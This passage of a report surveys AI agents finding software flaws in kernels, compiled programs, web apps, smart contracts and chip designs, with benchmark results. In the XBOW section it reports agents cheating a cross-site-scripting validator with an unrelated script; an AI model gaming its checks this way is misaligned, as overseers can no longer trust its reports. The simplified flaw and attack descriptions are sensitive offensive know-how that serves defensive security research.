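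The table covers all organizations that publish CVEs, so its figures are much higher. They come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, updated on 5 December 2026.

| Month | All CVEs | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,009 | 1,245 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
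| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

November 2025 had unusually few CVEs, but the total for November 2026 was still more than four times the 2025 average of about 4,000 a month. The rise began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, although Anthropic was already using the model by then.

Part of the increase comes from how organizations count. Mozilla's separate advisories produce more CVEs for the same number of flaws, which makes it hard to compare recent Firefox releases with older ones. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported 167 security patches in Firefox 159 alone. Epoch AI also notes that more people may now be looking for flaws, and that its data uses publication dates, not discovery dates.

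Anthropic's searches of open-source code can account for only a small part of the rise. By the end of November, the company had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). From April to November, organizations published about 59,000 more CVEs than they would have at the 2025 rate. Companies searching their own products with AI probably account for some of the difference, but Epoch AI's monthly totals don't show how anyone found the flaws.

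## Operating system kernels, drivers, firmware and compiled programs

An operating system's kernel, the core that controls memory and hardware for every other program, gets most of its input as system calls. These are requests from programs to open a file, send a packet or operate a device. One call often needs the result of another, so a fuzzer has to generate sequences of calls, whereas a fuzzer for a video decoder writes each input as a single file. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, generates such sequences and has run continuously on Linux since 2016.

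### Describing system calls to a fuzzer

Syzkaller needs a description of each call it makes. Many calls go through `ioctl`, which passes a device driver a command number and a pointer to some data. Each driver defines its own commands, and the type of the data depends on the command. To list the virtual disks that Linux's device mapper manages, for example, a program opens the file `/dev/mapper/control` and then calls `ioctl` with the command number 3241737474. A fuzzer guessing at random would almost never hit that number. In simplified form, the description looks like this:

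```
openat$dm("/dev/mapper/control") fd_dm
ioctl$DM_LIST_DEVICES(fd_dm, DM_LIST_DEVICES, ptr[dm_ioctl])
```

Opening the file produces a handle called `fd_dm`, which the second call needs. Experts wrote most of these descriptions by hand and left many gaps. In *KernelGPT*, Yang, Zhao and Zhang (2024) examined 359 driver and network-socket interfaces and found that 141 lacked at least one description. They had GPT-4 write the missing descriptions.

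KernelGPT starts with the function that handles a driver's `ioctl` calls. The device mapper's handler only passes its arguments to another function, `ctl_ioctl`, so GPT-4 names that function as missing and KernelGPT fetches its code. In the second round, GPT-4 identifies one command and names another missing function. This continues for up to five rounds. GPT-4 then infers the type of data that each command takes and which calls need the result of another. If syzkaller's checking tools find an error, such as an undefined type, GPT-4 receives the error message and corrects the description.

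An earlier tool, SyzDescribe, used static analysis with fixed rules. It got the device mapper's file name wrong because it read the field where most drivers keep it, and this driver uses a different one. GPT-4 chose the right field. It also recognized when one field held the length of another, which lets the fuzzer build consistent data.

KernelGPT added 532 descriptions to syzkaller's existing 3,903 at a cost of $34. In 24-hour runs, the new descriptions raised coverage by only 2.3%, but they helped syzkaller find 24 previously unknown bugs, 11 of which received CVEs. The existing descriptions could not have triggered any of the 24, and 17 were in drivers and sockets that previously had no descriptions. Yang and colleagues also checked 313 of the new `ioctl` descriptions by hand and found 3 with a wrong command number and 9 with a wrong type.

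They left out drivers that need particular hardware. A fuzzer running in a virtual machine usually can't test these drivers, but static checkers such as KNighter's can analyze them without the hardware.

### A race in the bonding driver

Good descriptions don't help much with race conditions, which depend on the order in which two threads act. In *SoK: From Crash to Patch*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 fixed Linux bugs reported by syzbot, Google's service for running syzkaller. They found that 44.7% of the concurrency bugs had no input that reproduced them, compared with 22.4% of the others. The ksmbd flaw that o3 found in 2025 also depended on timing.

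In October 2026, Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University reported finding about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel by combining Claude Opus 4.6 with fuzzing and KASAN, the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer. More than 20 of the bugs had received CVEs, and the researchers were still reporting the rest.

One of them, CVE-2026-31419, is in the bonding driver, which makes several network interfaces act as one. In broadcast mode, the driver sends every packet through every interface. It copies the packet for each interface except the last, which gets the original to avoid an extra copy. The kernel frees the original after sending it, but another thread can add an interface while the driver is working through the list of interfaces.

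| Step | Thread sending a packet | Thread changing the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is not the last interface, so it gets a copy | |
| 2 | B is the last interface, so it gets the original, which the kernel frees | |
| 3 | | Adds C after B |
| 4 | C is now the last interface, so the driver uses the freed original again | |

The fix changes one line. The driver now counts the interfaces before the loop starts and compares its position with that count, which stays the same when another thread changes the list.

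Fuzzing and review missed the flaw for more than four years. A fuzzer can easily run the code that sends packets and the code that adds interfaces, but after that neither produces new coverage. Running them in the order that triggers the flaw takes no new branch until the kernel misuses the freed packet, so a fuzzer guided by coverage moves on to other code instead of continuing to try the two together.

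The agent identified the related functions on both sides of the race. It then used syzkaller's focus areas feature to make the fuzzer more often run and mutate inputs that reach those functions. This doesn't control the timing of the two threads, but it gives the race many more chances to occur. The crash report showed only a use-after-free in the function that copies packets, and there was no reliable way to reproduce the crash. The agent proposed the race as the cause and, after many failures over several hours, wrote a proof of concept that confirmed it.

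Bajaj and colleagues did not compare this with running syzkaller alone for the same time, so nobody knows how many of the 200 crashes the fuzzer would have found anyway. The bonding race is better evidence for the agent's contribution, because years of ordinary fuzzing had missed it.

The kernel's developers rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-31419* (2026). They reasoned that an attacker with an account on the machine controls both threads and can trigger the race reliably. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, considered the attack more complex and gave the flaw 7.0.

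### Reproducing reported kernel bugs

Agents also report kernel bugs from reading code alone. For example, Google's Sashiko reviews proposed changes to Linux and emails its findings to the developers. In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to turn 100 of Sashiko's reports into proofs of concept. Of these reports, 61 needed something other than a standard virtual machine, such as a different type of processor, several cores or extra software for Bluetooth.

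The ReproCue system first reproduced 317 old kernel bugs and recorded the steps and common failures for each part of the kernel. For a new bug report, one agent writes the proof of concept and another builds the kernel and sets up the machine. If a run fails, the system uses the records to decide whether to change the proof of concept or the machine.

ReproCue produced a matching crash for 49 of the 100 reports. An earlier agent, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, did so for 10, and a fuzzer aimed at the suspicious code did so for 9 with 24 hours per report. ReproCue succeeded on 5 of 10 reports about drivers, while the other two systems succeeded on none. A report that ReproCue couldn't reproduce may still be correct.

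Maintainers confirmed 34 of the 49 bugs (69%), but only 9.3% of the bugs reported in a sample of Sashiko's emails. Part of the gap comes from selection, because a report with a matching crash is already very likely to be true, while Sashiko's emails include its mistakes.

### An inverted check in Apple's kernel

Apple publishes the source code of most of its kernel, XNU, which runs on Macs and iPhones. Bajaj and colleagues gave agents every combination of a kernel module and a class of flaw to look for, then tested the results on a version of XNU with KASAN. One agent found a flaw in `recvmsg_x`, a system call that receives several network messages at once. Each message can go into several separate pieces of memory, and the kernel keeps a list of them that it tries to reuse for the next message. In simplified form:

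```c
/* reuse the list if it is large enough, otherwise make a new one */
if (list->max_pieces <= message.pieces)
    reset(list);
```

The comparison is reversed. If the old list has room for four pieces and the next message needs eight, the kernel reuses the old list and writes past its end. It needlessly makes a new list when the old one has room for eight and the message needs four. The code works correctly when the two numbers are equal, so a program that uses the same number of pieces for every message never triggers the flaw.

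The flaw was in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026, and any ordinary program could trigger it. A reader can find it by comparing the code with the comment above it. To find it, a fuzzer would need a harness that varied the number of pieces from message to message within one call and controlled the incoming network data. Apple intended the call only for its own software, which may also have kept people from testing it.

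### What compilation removes

Companies ship most commercial programs only as machine code, and the same is true of most firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. A compiler produces machine code from source code and throws away what the processor doesn't need. A decompiler tries to reverse the process. Its output for the first part of `read_records` might look like this:

```c
int sub_401A30(int64_t a1)
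{
    if (*(int *)(a1 + 8) != 2)
        return -1;

    unsigned int v1 = sub_4018C0(a1);
    void *v2 = malloc(16 * v1);
```

The multiplication is still there, so a careful reader could find the flaw, but the comments and nearly all the names are gone. The connection is now a plain number, `a1`, and its `state` field is whatever is stored eight bytes after that address. Nothing shows that 2 means `READY`, or that `v1` comes from the network, unless the reader works out what `sub_4018C0` does.

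### Matching functions across processors

Early machine-learning methods for compiled code looked for copies of known flaws. One vulnerable library can end up in hundreds of devices with different processors, and the same function compiles to different instructions on each processor. *Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2017) presented Gemini, which compares functions by their structure.

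Gemini turns each function into a graph whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are the possible jumps between them. For each block it records features that tend to survive a change of processor, such as the number of calls and arithmetic instructions. A neural network converts the graph into a list of numbers, or vector. The similarity of two functions with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

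(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

Gemini trains on pairs of compiled functions. Training moves the two functions' vectors closer together if they came from the same source code and farther apart if they didn't. To search for Heartbleed, Gemini computes the vulnerable function's vector once and looks for functions with nearby vectors in a collection of firmware.

Xu and colleagues' network scored a randomly chosen true match above a randomly chosen unrelated function 97.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an earlier system, Genius. In a search that included 100,000 unrelated functions, an average of about 2,900 would still score higher than the true match. The vulnerable and repaired versions of a function may also differ by only a few instructions, so they look nearly identical. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining the network on examples that experts had judged. On average,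 the retrained networks' top 50 results included 25 more vulnerable firmware images than Genius's did.

Later methods improved the matching. Song and colleagues (2022) reported in *Multi-relational Instruction Association Graph for Cross-architecture Binary Similarity Comparison* that their method ranked the right function first in 92% of searches. Speed was sometimes a problem. *Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection* (2024) compared 15 methods and found that one would need more than six months to process the study's whole collection of firmware. None of these methods can find a new kind of mistake, because each search starts from a function already known to be vulnerable.

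### Decompiled code for agents

Language models can look for new flaws in compiled programs, but they usually need a decompiler. Bajaj and colleagues found that models did poorly on the machine code of Windows drivers and that the quality of the decompiled code strongly affected the results. They improved angr, an open-source analysis tool, so that its decompiler recovered the types of variables throughout a program and recognized the Windows kernel's types.

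Much correct code looks dangerous without type information. If an agent doesn't know that `a1` points to a connection record, a read at `a1 + 8` could look like an access outside a buffer. Once the decompiler recovers the record's layout, the agent can see that the code is reading an ordinary field. The researchers also had a model give meaningful names to the variables and then the functions, which led to better hypotheses.

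The researchers asked agents to explore what a driver was for and guess what might go wrong in it before showing them the detailed code. Agents that skipped this step tended to fixate on pointer accesses, which are everywhere in decompiled code, and sometimes ignored the driver's purpose. The researchers drew these conclusions from experience and published no measurements of the effect. Decompilation isn't always essential. In one test on an Apple driver, the decompiler was accidentally not running, and the agent still found problems using a basic tool that lists machine instructions.

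Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program. They then gave other runs of the model both the reconstruction and the compiled program, so the model could check its findings against the real instructions. They reported flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware, but as of April 2026 none had been both fixed and published.

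### SLYP and the Windows services

In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) measured how much tools help. They built an agent called SLYP and tested it on Windows services that run with high privileges and accept requests from less privileged programs through a system called COM.

Many of these services handle several requests at once, which can cause races. In one flaw from 2024, a print service read a pointer to a buffer, freed the buffer, and stored a pointer to a new one, all without a lock. Two requests could both read the old pointer and free the same buffer. In the decompiled code, the shared pointer appears only as `*((_QWORD *)this + 10)`, the eleventh 8-byte slot in an object. An agent has to recognize the same slot in other functions and check whether any of those functions uses a lock.

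SLYP has 33 tools in three groups:

- Nine tools explore the program with the commercial decompiler IDA Pro. C++ programs often call a function through a table of pointers, which hides its name. SLYP traces the object back to where the program created it and fills in the function's name where it can.
- Fourteen tools provide information about COM, such as how to start a service and what arguments its functions take.
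- Ten tools compile a proof of concept, run it in a Windows virtual machine and inspect any crash with a debugger.

The test covered 20 COM objects with 379 functions that other programs could call, and 64 of those functions were vulnerable. In a second test, the agents received reports of 40 flaws and had to trigger each one. The general agents, Codex and Claude Code, were tested first with only basic tools for reading decompiled code, then with all of SLYP's tools.

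| Agent and model | Vulnerable functions found, out of 64 | False reports | Flaws triggered, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP, GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4, basic tools | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4, all tools | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| SLYP, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6, basic tools | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6, all tools | 62 | 4 | 26 |

With only basic tools, the general agents scored 0 because they had no way to compile and run a proof of concept on Windows. Adding only that ability raised each from 0 to 13. With all the tools, the general agents nearly matched SLYP, so the tools made much more difference than the design of the agent. The model mattered more for triggering flaws than for finding them. SLYP with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 still found 42 vulnerable functions but triggered only 5 of the 40 flaws.

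SLYP could have missed flaws in these services despite its perfect scores, because Lee and colleagues built the list of 64 only from confirmed findings by SLYP, Codex and Claude Code and flaws that other researchers had reported. The scores also use each agent's best of three runs on each object. Even so, a static analyzer designed for COM races, which Lee and colleagues rebuilt and improved, found at most 35 of the 64, in a configuration that also gave 216 false reports.

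Lee and colleagues reported 39 zero-days to Microsoft, 31 in services and 8 in the kernel and its drivers. Microsoft marked one of the kernel reports as a duplicate. They received 23 CVEs and $203,000 in rewards. To search the kernel, they changed the prompt and left out the COM tools. Microsoft publishes debugging symbols for its programs, which restore many of the names that compilation removes. SLYP wouldn't have this advantage with most other companies' software.

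### Rejecting false hypotheses about drivers

Bajaj and colleagues used agents to look for vulnerabilities in Windows drivers from Microsoft and other companies. They did not run the drivers, because that would have required setting up a suitable test environment for each one. Most of the agents' hypotheses were false, so the researchers had the agents test them with symbolic execution.

Suppose an agent reports the multiplication in `read_records` but overlooks a check, in a function called earlier, that limits `count` to 1,000. The agent writes a script for angr that follows the path through both functions and asks the solver for an *n* that meets two conditions:

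*n* ≤ 1,000 and (16 × *n*) mod 2³² < 16 × *n*.

No such number exists because the multiplication first wraps at 268,435,456, so the agent can drop the report. Bajaj and colleagues found that this step removed many such hypotheses.

The scripts followed at most three layers of function calls to keep the number of paths manageable, so a false report could survive if the check that disproved it was outside those layers. The agents also had to identify values that a driver sets up in memory only when it runs, and a wrong value could make the solver reject a real flaw or keep a false one. The agents then tried to write an input that would trigger each reported flaw. This rarely worked, but when it did, the flaw was very likely to be real. People had to judge the remaining reports.

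### Firmware and the Bluetooth keys

For firmware, the researchers first asked the agent which open-source projects a device's software probably contained. Manufacturers often use an old copy of a library and don't apply later security fixes. The agent looked for known flaws that were still present, then read the library's source code for new ones and checked whether the device's copy could reach the vulnerable code. This serves the same purpose as Gemini's search for copied functions, but can also find unreported flaws. When the researchers asked for vulnerabilities directly, the agent produced many guesses that were hard to confirm.

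Checking a finding often required the physical device. The agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, and recommended brands and models. A person also had to handle the devices while the agent installed software on the sniffer.

One false report concerned code that fills two Bluetooth security keys with zeros. According to a comment in the code, this is a temporary way to silence a warning. Keys that anyone can guess would make encryption useless, so the agent reported an encryption vulnerability. When the researchers had it validate the report, the recorded traffic turned out to be unencrypted, and the firmware's configuration never activated this code, so the agent withdrew the report. Whether the device should have encrypted its traffic is a separate question, which the agent could not have identified from these lines alone.

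## Web applications, smart contracts and chip designs

Web applications, smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) and chip designs seldom crash when their security fails. KASAN can stop a kernel that misuses memory, but a web application that shows a customer someone else's invoice keeps running normally. A tool that searches these systems for vulnerabilities therefore needs an oracle other than a crash, and people can trust its reports only as far as they can trust that oracle.

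### Planting a secret in a web application

Injection flaws are among the easiest to confirm. XBOW, a company that sells an AI system for testing web applications, hides a long random string where no visitor should be able to reach it, such as in the server's files or database. An agent then attacks the application. If it returns the string, it must have got past the application's protections, because the string is impossible to guess. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes these checks, which XBOW calls validators. They use ordinary code rather than a language model to compare the strings.

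XBOW can't plant anything on someone else's live website, so it asks the agent for evidence that a validator, written in ordinary code, can test. For a suspected database injection, the agent supplies one request that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five. The validator sends both and times the replies. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address, and the validator opens it in a browser to check whether the injected script runs on the right site.

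Agents sometimes cheated. One validator for cross-site scripting accepted any address that made a message box appear, so an agent gave it an address that was itself a small script unrelated to the site. Another agent made a quoting mistake and read the password file on its own machine instead of the server's. XBOW could prevent such errors by requiring a script that fetches any file by name, but Dolan-Gavitt notes that a stricter test also rejects more real flaws.

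Planted strings are harder to fake, but retrieving one does not prove that an agent found a vulnerability. Software for home file servers, for example, often lets its owner read every file on the machine, so the agent may only have used an intended feature.

XBOW ran its agents on web applications from Docker Hub, a site where developers share ready-to-run software. By August 2025 it had reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more waiting. Just over half of the 174 were cross-site scripting, and only one was a database injection. Another of the 174, CVE-2025-27888, was in the database Apache Druid. Druid built a web address by joining pieces of text, so a visitor could make the server send its request to a different machine. The agent proved this by fetching a string from a server that only Druid could reach.

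### XBOW's record on HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and its leaderboards rank researchers by reputation. HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* reports that XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard in 2025. Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had then come first worldwide for the second quarter and had stopped competing for rank.

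XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* states that XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and that the companies confirmed every one as real, but the article's own counts contradict this. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303. They or XBOW had closed 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable, and 158 still awaited a decision.

Companies had therefore accepted 433 of the 886 decided reports, or 49%. If every duplicate also described a real flaw, the share would be 72%. Some of the reports marked "informative" may also have been correct, since certain companies exclude classes of flaw from their programmes. These are good results for an automated system on unfamiliar live websites. However, XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne requires, and the company has not published how many they rejected.

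### Who may see what

Missing authorization is much harder to confirm. This Python code shows an invoice that belongs to an organization:

```python
@app.route("/org/<int:org_id>/invoice/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(org_id, invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
    if invoice.org_id != org_id:
        abort(404)
    return jsonify(invoice.to_dict())
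```

The code checks that the visitor has logged in and that the invoice belongs to the organization named in the address, but it doesn't check that the visitor belongs to that organization. Because the visitor chooses both the invoice number and the organization number, anyone with an account can read any invoice by supplying a matching pair.

The kind of taint analysis IRIS uses can follow `invoice_id` from the address to the database, but safe code sends it along the same path. If the page showed public price lists instead of invoices, the same code would be harmless.

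Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested how well coding agents find missing authorization and five other classes of flaw. Semgrep sells a code scanner that competes with such agents, so it had an interest in the outcome. It ran Claude Code (with Sonnet 4) and Codex (with o4-mini) on 11 open-source Python applications totaling more than 800,000 lines, using a short prompt for each class of flaw. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 reports by hand, and the table shows how many were real.

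| Class of flaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization for an object, such as an invoice | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Bypassed login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| Database injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Server tricked into sending requests | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| All | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

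Claude Code seems to have done best on missing authorization, but 10 of the 13 such flaws it found were in a single application, where all 10 of its reports were right. Only 3 of its 49 reports on the other applications were right. The results also varied between runs, with three runs of the same prompt on the same application giving 3, 6 and 11 reports that only partly overlapped.

Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) looked at why the authorization reports were wrong. (IDOR, short for insecure direct object reference, is the usual name for the flaw in `show_invoice`.) In 22 of Claude Code's 59 reports, the application either had no check or kept it in the same function or file, and 14 of these reports were real, one more than in the earlier count. None of the other 37 was real. In those, the check was in another file or the web framework applied it automatically, and the agent reported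 a flaw without finding the check.

One of the real flaws, CVE-2025-59034, was in Indico, a program for organizing conferences. The mistake could be seen by reading a single function, which received the visitor's account in the variable `user` and then overwrote it with the account the visitor had asked about. The permission check that followed therefore tested whether the owner of the requested account could edit their own account. This was always true, so any user could view anyone's details.

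In newer tests, Semgrep (2026) compared general agents with its own product. The product uses fixed rules to trace each value from the request to the database, then has a model judge whether the permission check covers the same object. Semgrep reported that its product found 59.9% of the known authorization flaws in four programs, compared with 13.9% for Anthropic's Claude Security running Mythos and 11.3% for OpenAI's Codex Security. Claude Security had higher precision, at 80.1% compared with 57.5% for Semgrep's product.

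Semgrep did not explain how it chose the 275 pieces of code used to score the tools. If many of them came from its own product's findings, the test would favour that product. Its explanation for the gap is still plausible. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that models on their own miss up to 90% of an application's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests.

### Finding out the rules

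Testers can check whether an application enforces a privacy rule by planting a string where ordinary users should not be able to see it. XBOW's staff planted strings this way in Redmine, a project-management program, and an agent found a way to read one. Reading the string proves the flaw as firmly as retrieving a string planted in a database proves injection, but someone who understands the application has to choose the hiding places. The method also only works for flaws that reveal information, so it can't confirm, for example, that users can approve their own expenses.

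GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes agents that work out the rules from the code. They first divide a program into components and record what each is for, where it takes input and what an ordinary user can do. A model then suggests likely flaws, and a second run with no memory of the first checks each suggestion against those notes. The second run has to cite files and lines and describe a realistic attack.

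The method found a flaw in Outline, a program for shared documents, on its first run. Outline let anyone who could edit a document add a group of users to it, when it should have required permission to manage the document's users (CVE-2025-64487). An editor could thus give administrator rights to their own group. In WooCommerce, software for online shops, the agents found that any signed-in customer could see the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who had ordered as guests.

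Across 40 programs, the model suggested 1,003 flaws and its second run accepted 139, leaving 91 after GitHub removed duplicates. People rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, and kept 19. GitHub concluded that models are particularly good at logic flaws, partly because the second run accepted 25% of the suggested business-logic flaws, the highest rate for any class. The confirmed flaws in Outline and WooCommerce are better evidence, because the 25% represents only 6 of 24 suggestions and measures what the model accepted before anyone checked it.

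XBOW's agents now learn an application's rules by using it, as Muñoz (2026) describes in *Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"*. At first, one model listed arguments for and against each suspected flaw and then decided, but it had to guess what the application was supposed to allow. Agents now log in as an administrator, a manager or an ordinary user, browse without attacking anything, and record what each role can do. The validator compares suspected flaws with these records. Muñoz reports far fewer false positives but gives no figures. The approach may also miss some flaws. If an application openly shows everyone's salary to all employees, the agents may record that as normal.

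Running a proof of concept doesn't guarantee that a reported vulnerability is real. Bajaj and colleagues had agents install about 25 web applications locally and search them for vulnerabilities. The agents reported more than 200 and ran a proof of concept for each. Other agents then halved the list by keeping only flaws that a remote attacker could control. Human reviewers checked the remaining reports and found several critical vulnerabilities but also many false positives.

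The first was the test environment, where some attacks worked that would have failed in normal use. In a related case, an automated build process exposed the passwords of several critical applications, but only a developer who already had access to the organization's account could start it. The second was the agent's lack of knowledge about the business. An outside application had access to two users' accounts, and the agent concluded that one user could now reach the other's data, but both were supposed to see the same data.

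### Smart contracts and the profit test

The code and balance of a smart contract are public, and the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. Researchers can therefore copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and attack the copy without touching real money. Consider this function from a contract that manages a digital token:

```solidity
function estimateReward(uint256 amount) public returns (uint256) {
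    uint256 reward = amount / 100;
    balance[msg.sender] += reward;     // should only calculate
    return reward;
}
```

The function should only tell callers what reward they would earn, but it also pays them. It never crashes, and someone reading the code might wonder whether the payment is deliberate. A test can call the function on a copy of the blockchain, sell the tokens and compare the caller's money before and after. If the caller gains money at other people's expense, the contract has a flaw that matters, whatever its developers intended.

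GPTScan, an early tool from 2023, had a GPT model match functions against descriptions of known logic flaws and then checked the matches with static analysis. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberChainBench* that GPTScan's evaluation measured detection without requiring a working attack.

In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave each agent a contract's source code, a copy of the blockchain, a million units of the blockchain's currency and one hour. An attack counted if the agent gained at least 0.1 units, a threshold meant to exclude tiny gains from ordinary trading. To limit the effect of memorized attacks, they looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited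 19 of them, taking a simulated $4.6 million.

Two contracts account for 92% of that sum. Xiao and colleagues found that the money an attack yields depends mainly on how much the contract holds, not on how complex the flaw is, so the dollar total is a poor measure of an agent's skill at finding flaws. It can, however, show differences that a count of successful attacks would miss. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other pools of money with the same weakness.

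The researchers had chosen these contracts because they were vulnerable, so they also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two flaws. In one contract, the developers had left out the keyword `view`, which stops a function from changing anything, so a reward calculator credited its callers with tokens, much as `estimateReward` does. An outside researcher later rescued the money and returned it. The other flaw let anyone collect fees meant for a token's creator, and a real attacker used it four days after the agents found it. Together, the two attacks were worth $3,694 in simulation.

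### EVMbench and the tests that followed

OpenAI released EVMbench in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It contains 120 flaws from 40 public audits. The best agents tested on it detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a smaller set. Its developers concluded that finding flaws was harder than exploiting them.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested AI agents on 22 smart contracts that attackers had robbed after the release of every tested model. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. Yet none of five agents made a profit from any of the 22 contracts, even with six hours per contract. The agents reliably spotted mistakes within one function, such as a multiplication that overflows, but mostly missed flaws that involved several contracts.

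The contrast with SCONE-bench probably comes from different test conditions. Xiao and colleagues supplied balances and other details in the prompt and counted the best of eight attempts, while Peng and colleagues made their agents look up the chain's state and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. In any case, EVMbench's conclusion doesn't hold on these newer contracts.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, examined part of EVMbench and found at least four listed "high-severity" flaws that don't exist, because the described attacks fail. One supposedly let a trader cancel an order twice and get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract doesn't allow an order without an owner to be cancelled. EVMbench's detection test uses a language model to compare an agent's report with the audit, so an agent could score by repeating the auditors'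 mistake. Checking whether the attack made a profit on the copied chain would have exposed it.

Huang and colleagues built a larger test from 541 real attacks. Codex with GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 37.5% on detection and 43.7% on exploitation. The exploitation score is the average share of the original attacker's profit that the agent recovered on 200 contracts. For exploitation, the agent was given the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, and many of the attacks were old enough to be in its training data. The score therefore doesn't measure how many vulnerable contracts GPT-5.5 could find and exploit on its own.

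A profit test also misses real flaws. A flaw that lets a stranger permanently freeze every customer's savings earns the stranger nothing. A contract that holds no money yet would pass, even if it would lose everything after its first deposits. Some attacks need weeks of waiting or a victim's cooperation, which a short run on a copied chain doesn't include. Profit can also come from an ordinary price difference between two exchanges, without any flaw. *V2E* (2026) addresses this by requiring a proof of concept to trigger the suspected flaw as well as make money. It assumes that attackers are unlikely to target unprofitable flaws, which is reasonable for thieves but not for someone who wants to do damage.

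### Chip designs

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language such as Verilog before a factory makes it. The code looks like a program but describes circuits, which all update together at each tick of a clock. Finding flaws at this stage is especially valuable because the manufacturer usually can't change the circuits once the chip is made.

This circuit stores an encryption key. Software sets the key when the device starts, then turns on a lock that should prevent any change until the next reset.

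```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
    if (reset)
        locked <= 0;
    else if (write && addr == LOCK)
        locked <= data[0];              // can also clear the lock

    if (write && addr == KEY && !locked)
        key <= data;
end
```

The lock protects the key but not itself, so any program that can write to these addresses can turn the lock off and then replace the key. MITRE classifies this mistake as CWE-1231. The chip behaves exactly as the code describes, so simulating it shows nothing unusual unless someone has stated what the lock is for.

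A language model can read the chip's documentation and write that rule as a property, a statement that should hold at every tick:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
    locked |=> locked);
```

In words, if the lock is on at one tick, it must be on at the next, unless the chip is resetting. A simulator checks the property while it runs test programs, so it catches the flaw only if a test tries to clear the lock. A formal tool, much like symbolic execution, searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks the property. Here it would return a short sequence that turns the lock on and then writes zero to it. For a small circuit, the tool can also prove that no such sequence exists, but on a whole processor it may run out of time or memory first.

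The formal tool is an excellent oracle for whether the circuit obeys the property, but it can't tell whether the property is the right one. A model might plausibly write this instead:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
    locked |=> $stable(key));
```

This property requires that the key not change while the lock is on. The faulty circuit satisfies it, because an attacker turns the lock off first, so the tool would prove the property and the flaw would remain. The first property would instead produce a false positive if the designers meant to let a repair technician clear the lock, because it would fail on a correct chip. Someone who knows the design still has to read the properties, though a few lines like these take much less time to review than the circuit.

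Engineers can also test a processor design by running the same program on the design and on a trusted software model of the processor, then comparing the results after each instruction. A language model can write the test programs, and no one has to specify properties that the design must satisfy. But the comparison can find only bugs in behavior that the software model represents, and such models usually leave out timing, through which some chips leak secrets.

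Researchers often try these methods on designs from Hack@DAC, a contest whose organizers plant flaws in open-source chips. As in DARPA's contest, success on planted flaws is weaker evidence of how well a method would work on real designs. A commercial chip's documentation may also be incomplete, which leaves a model fewer rules to turn into properties.

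## 2024 to 2026: false reports and the work of checking them

A sanitizer, a planted string or a formal tool can confirm some flaws automatically. Maintainers have to check many other reports themselves, and that work grew quickly once language models made reports easy to write. In 2024 and 2025, maintainers struggled mainly with reports of flaws that didn't exist. By late 2026, most reports described something real, and maintainers spent their time deciding whether it mattered.

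### Ways a report can be wrong

The table gives examples for the function `read_records` from the first section.
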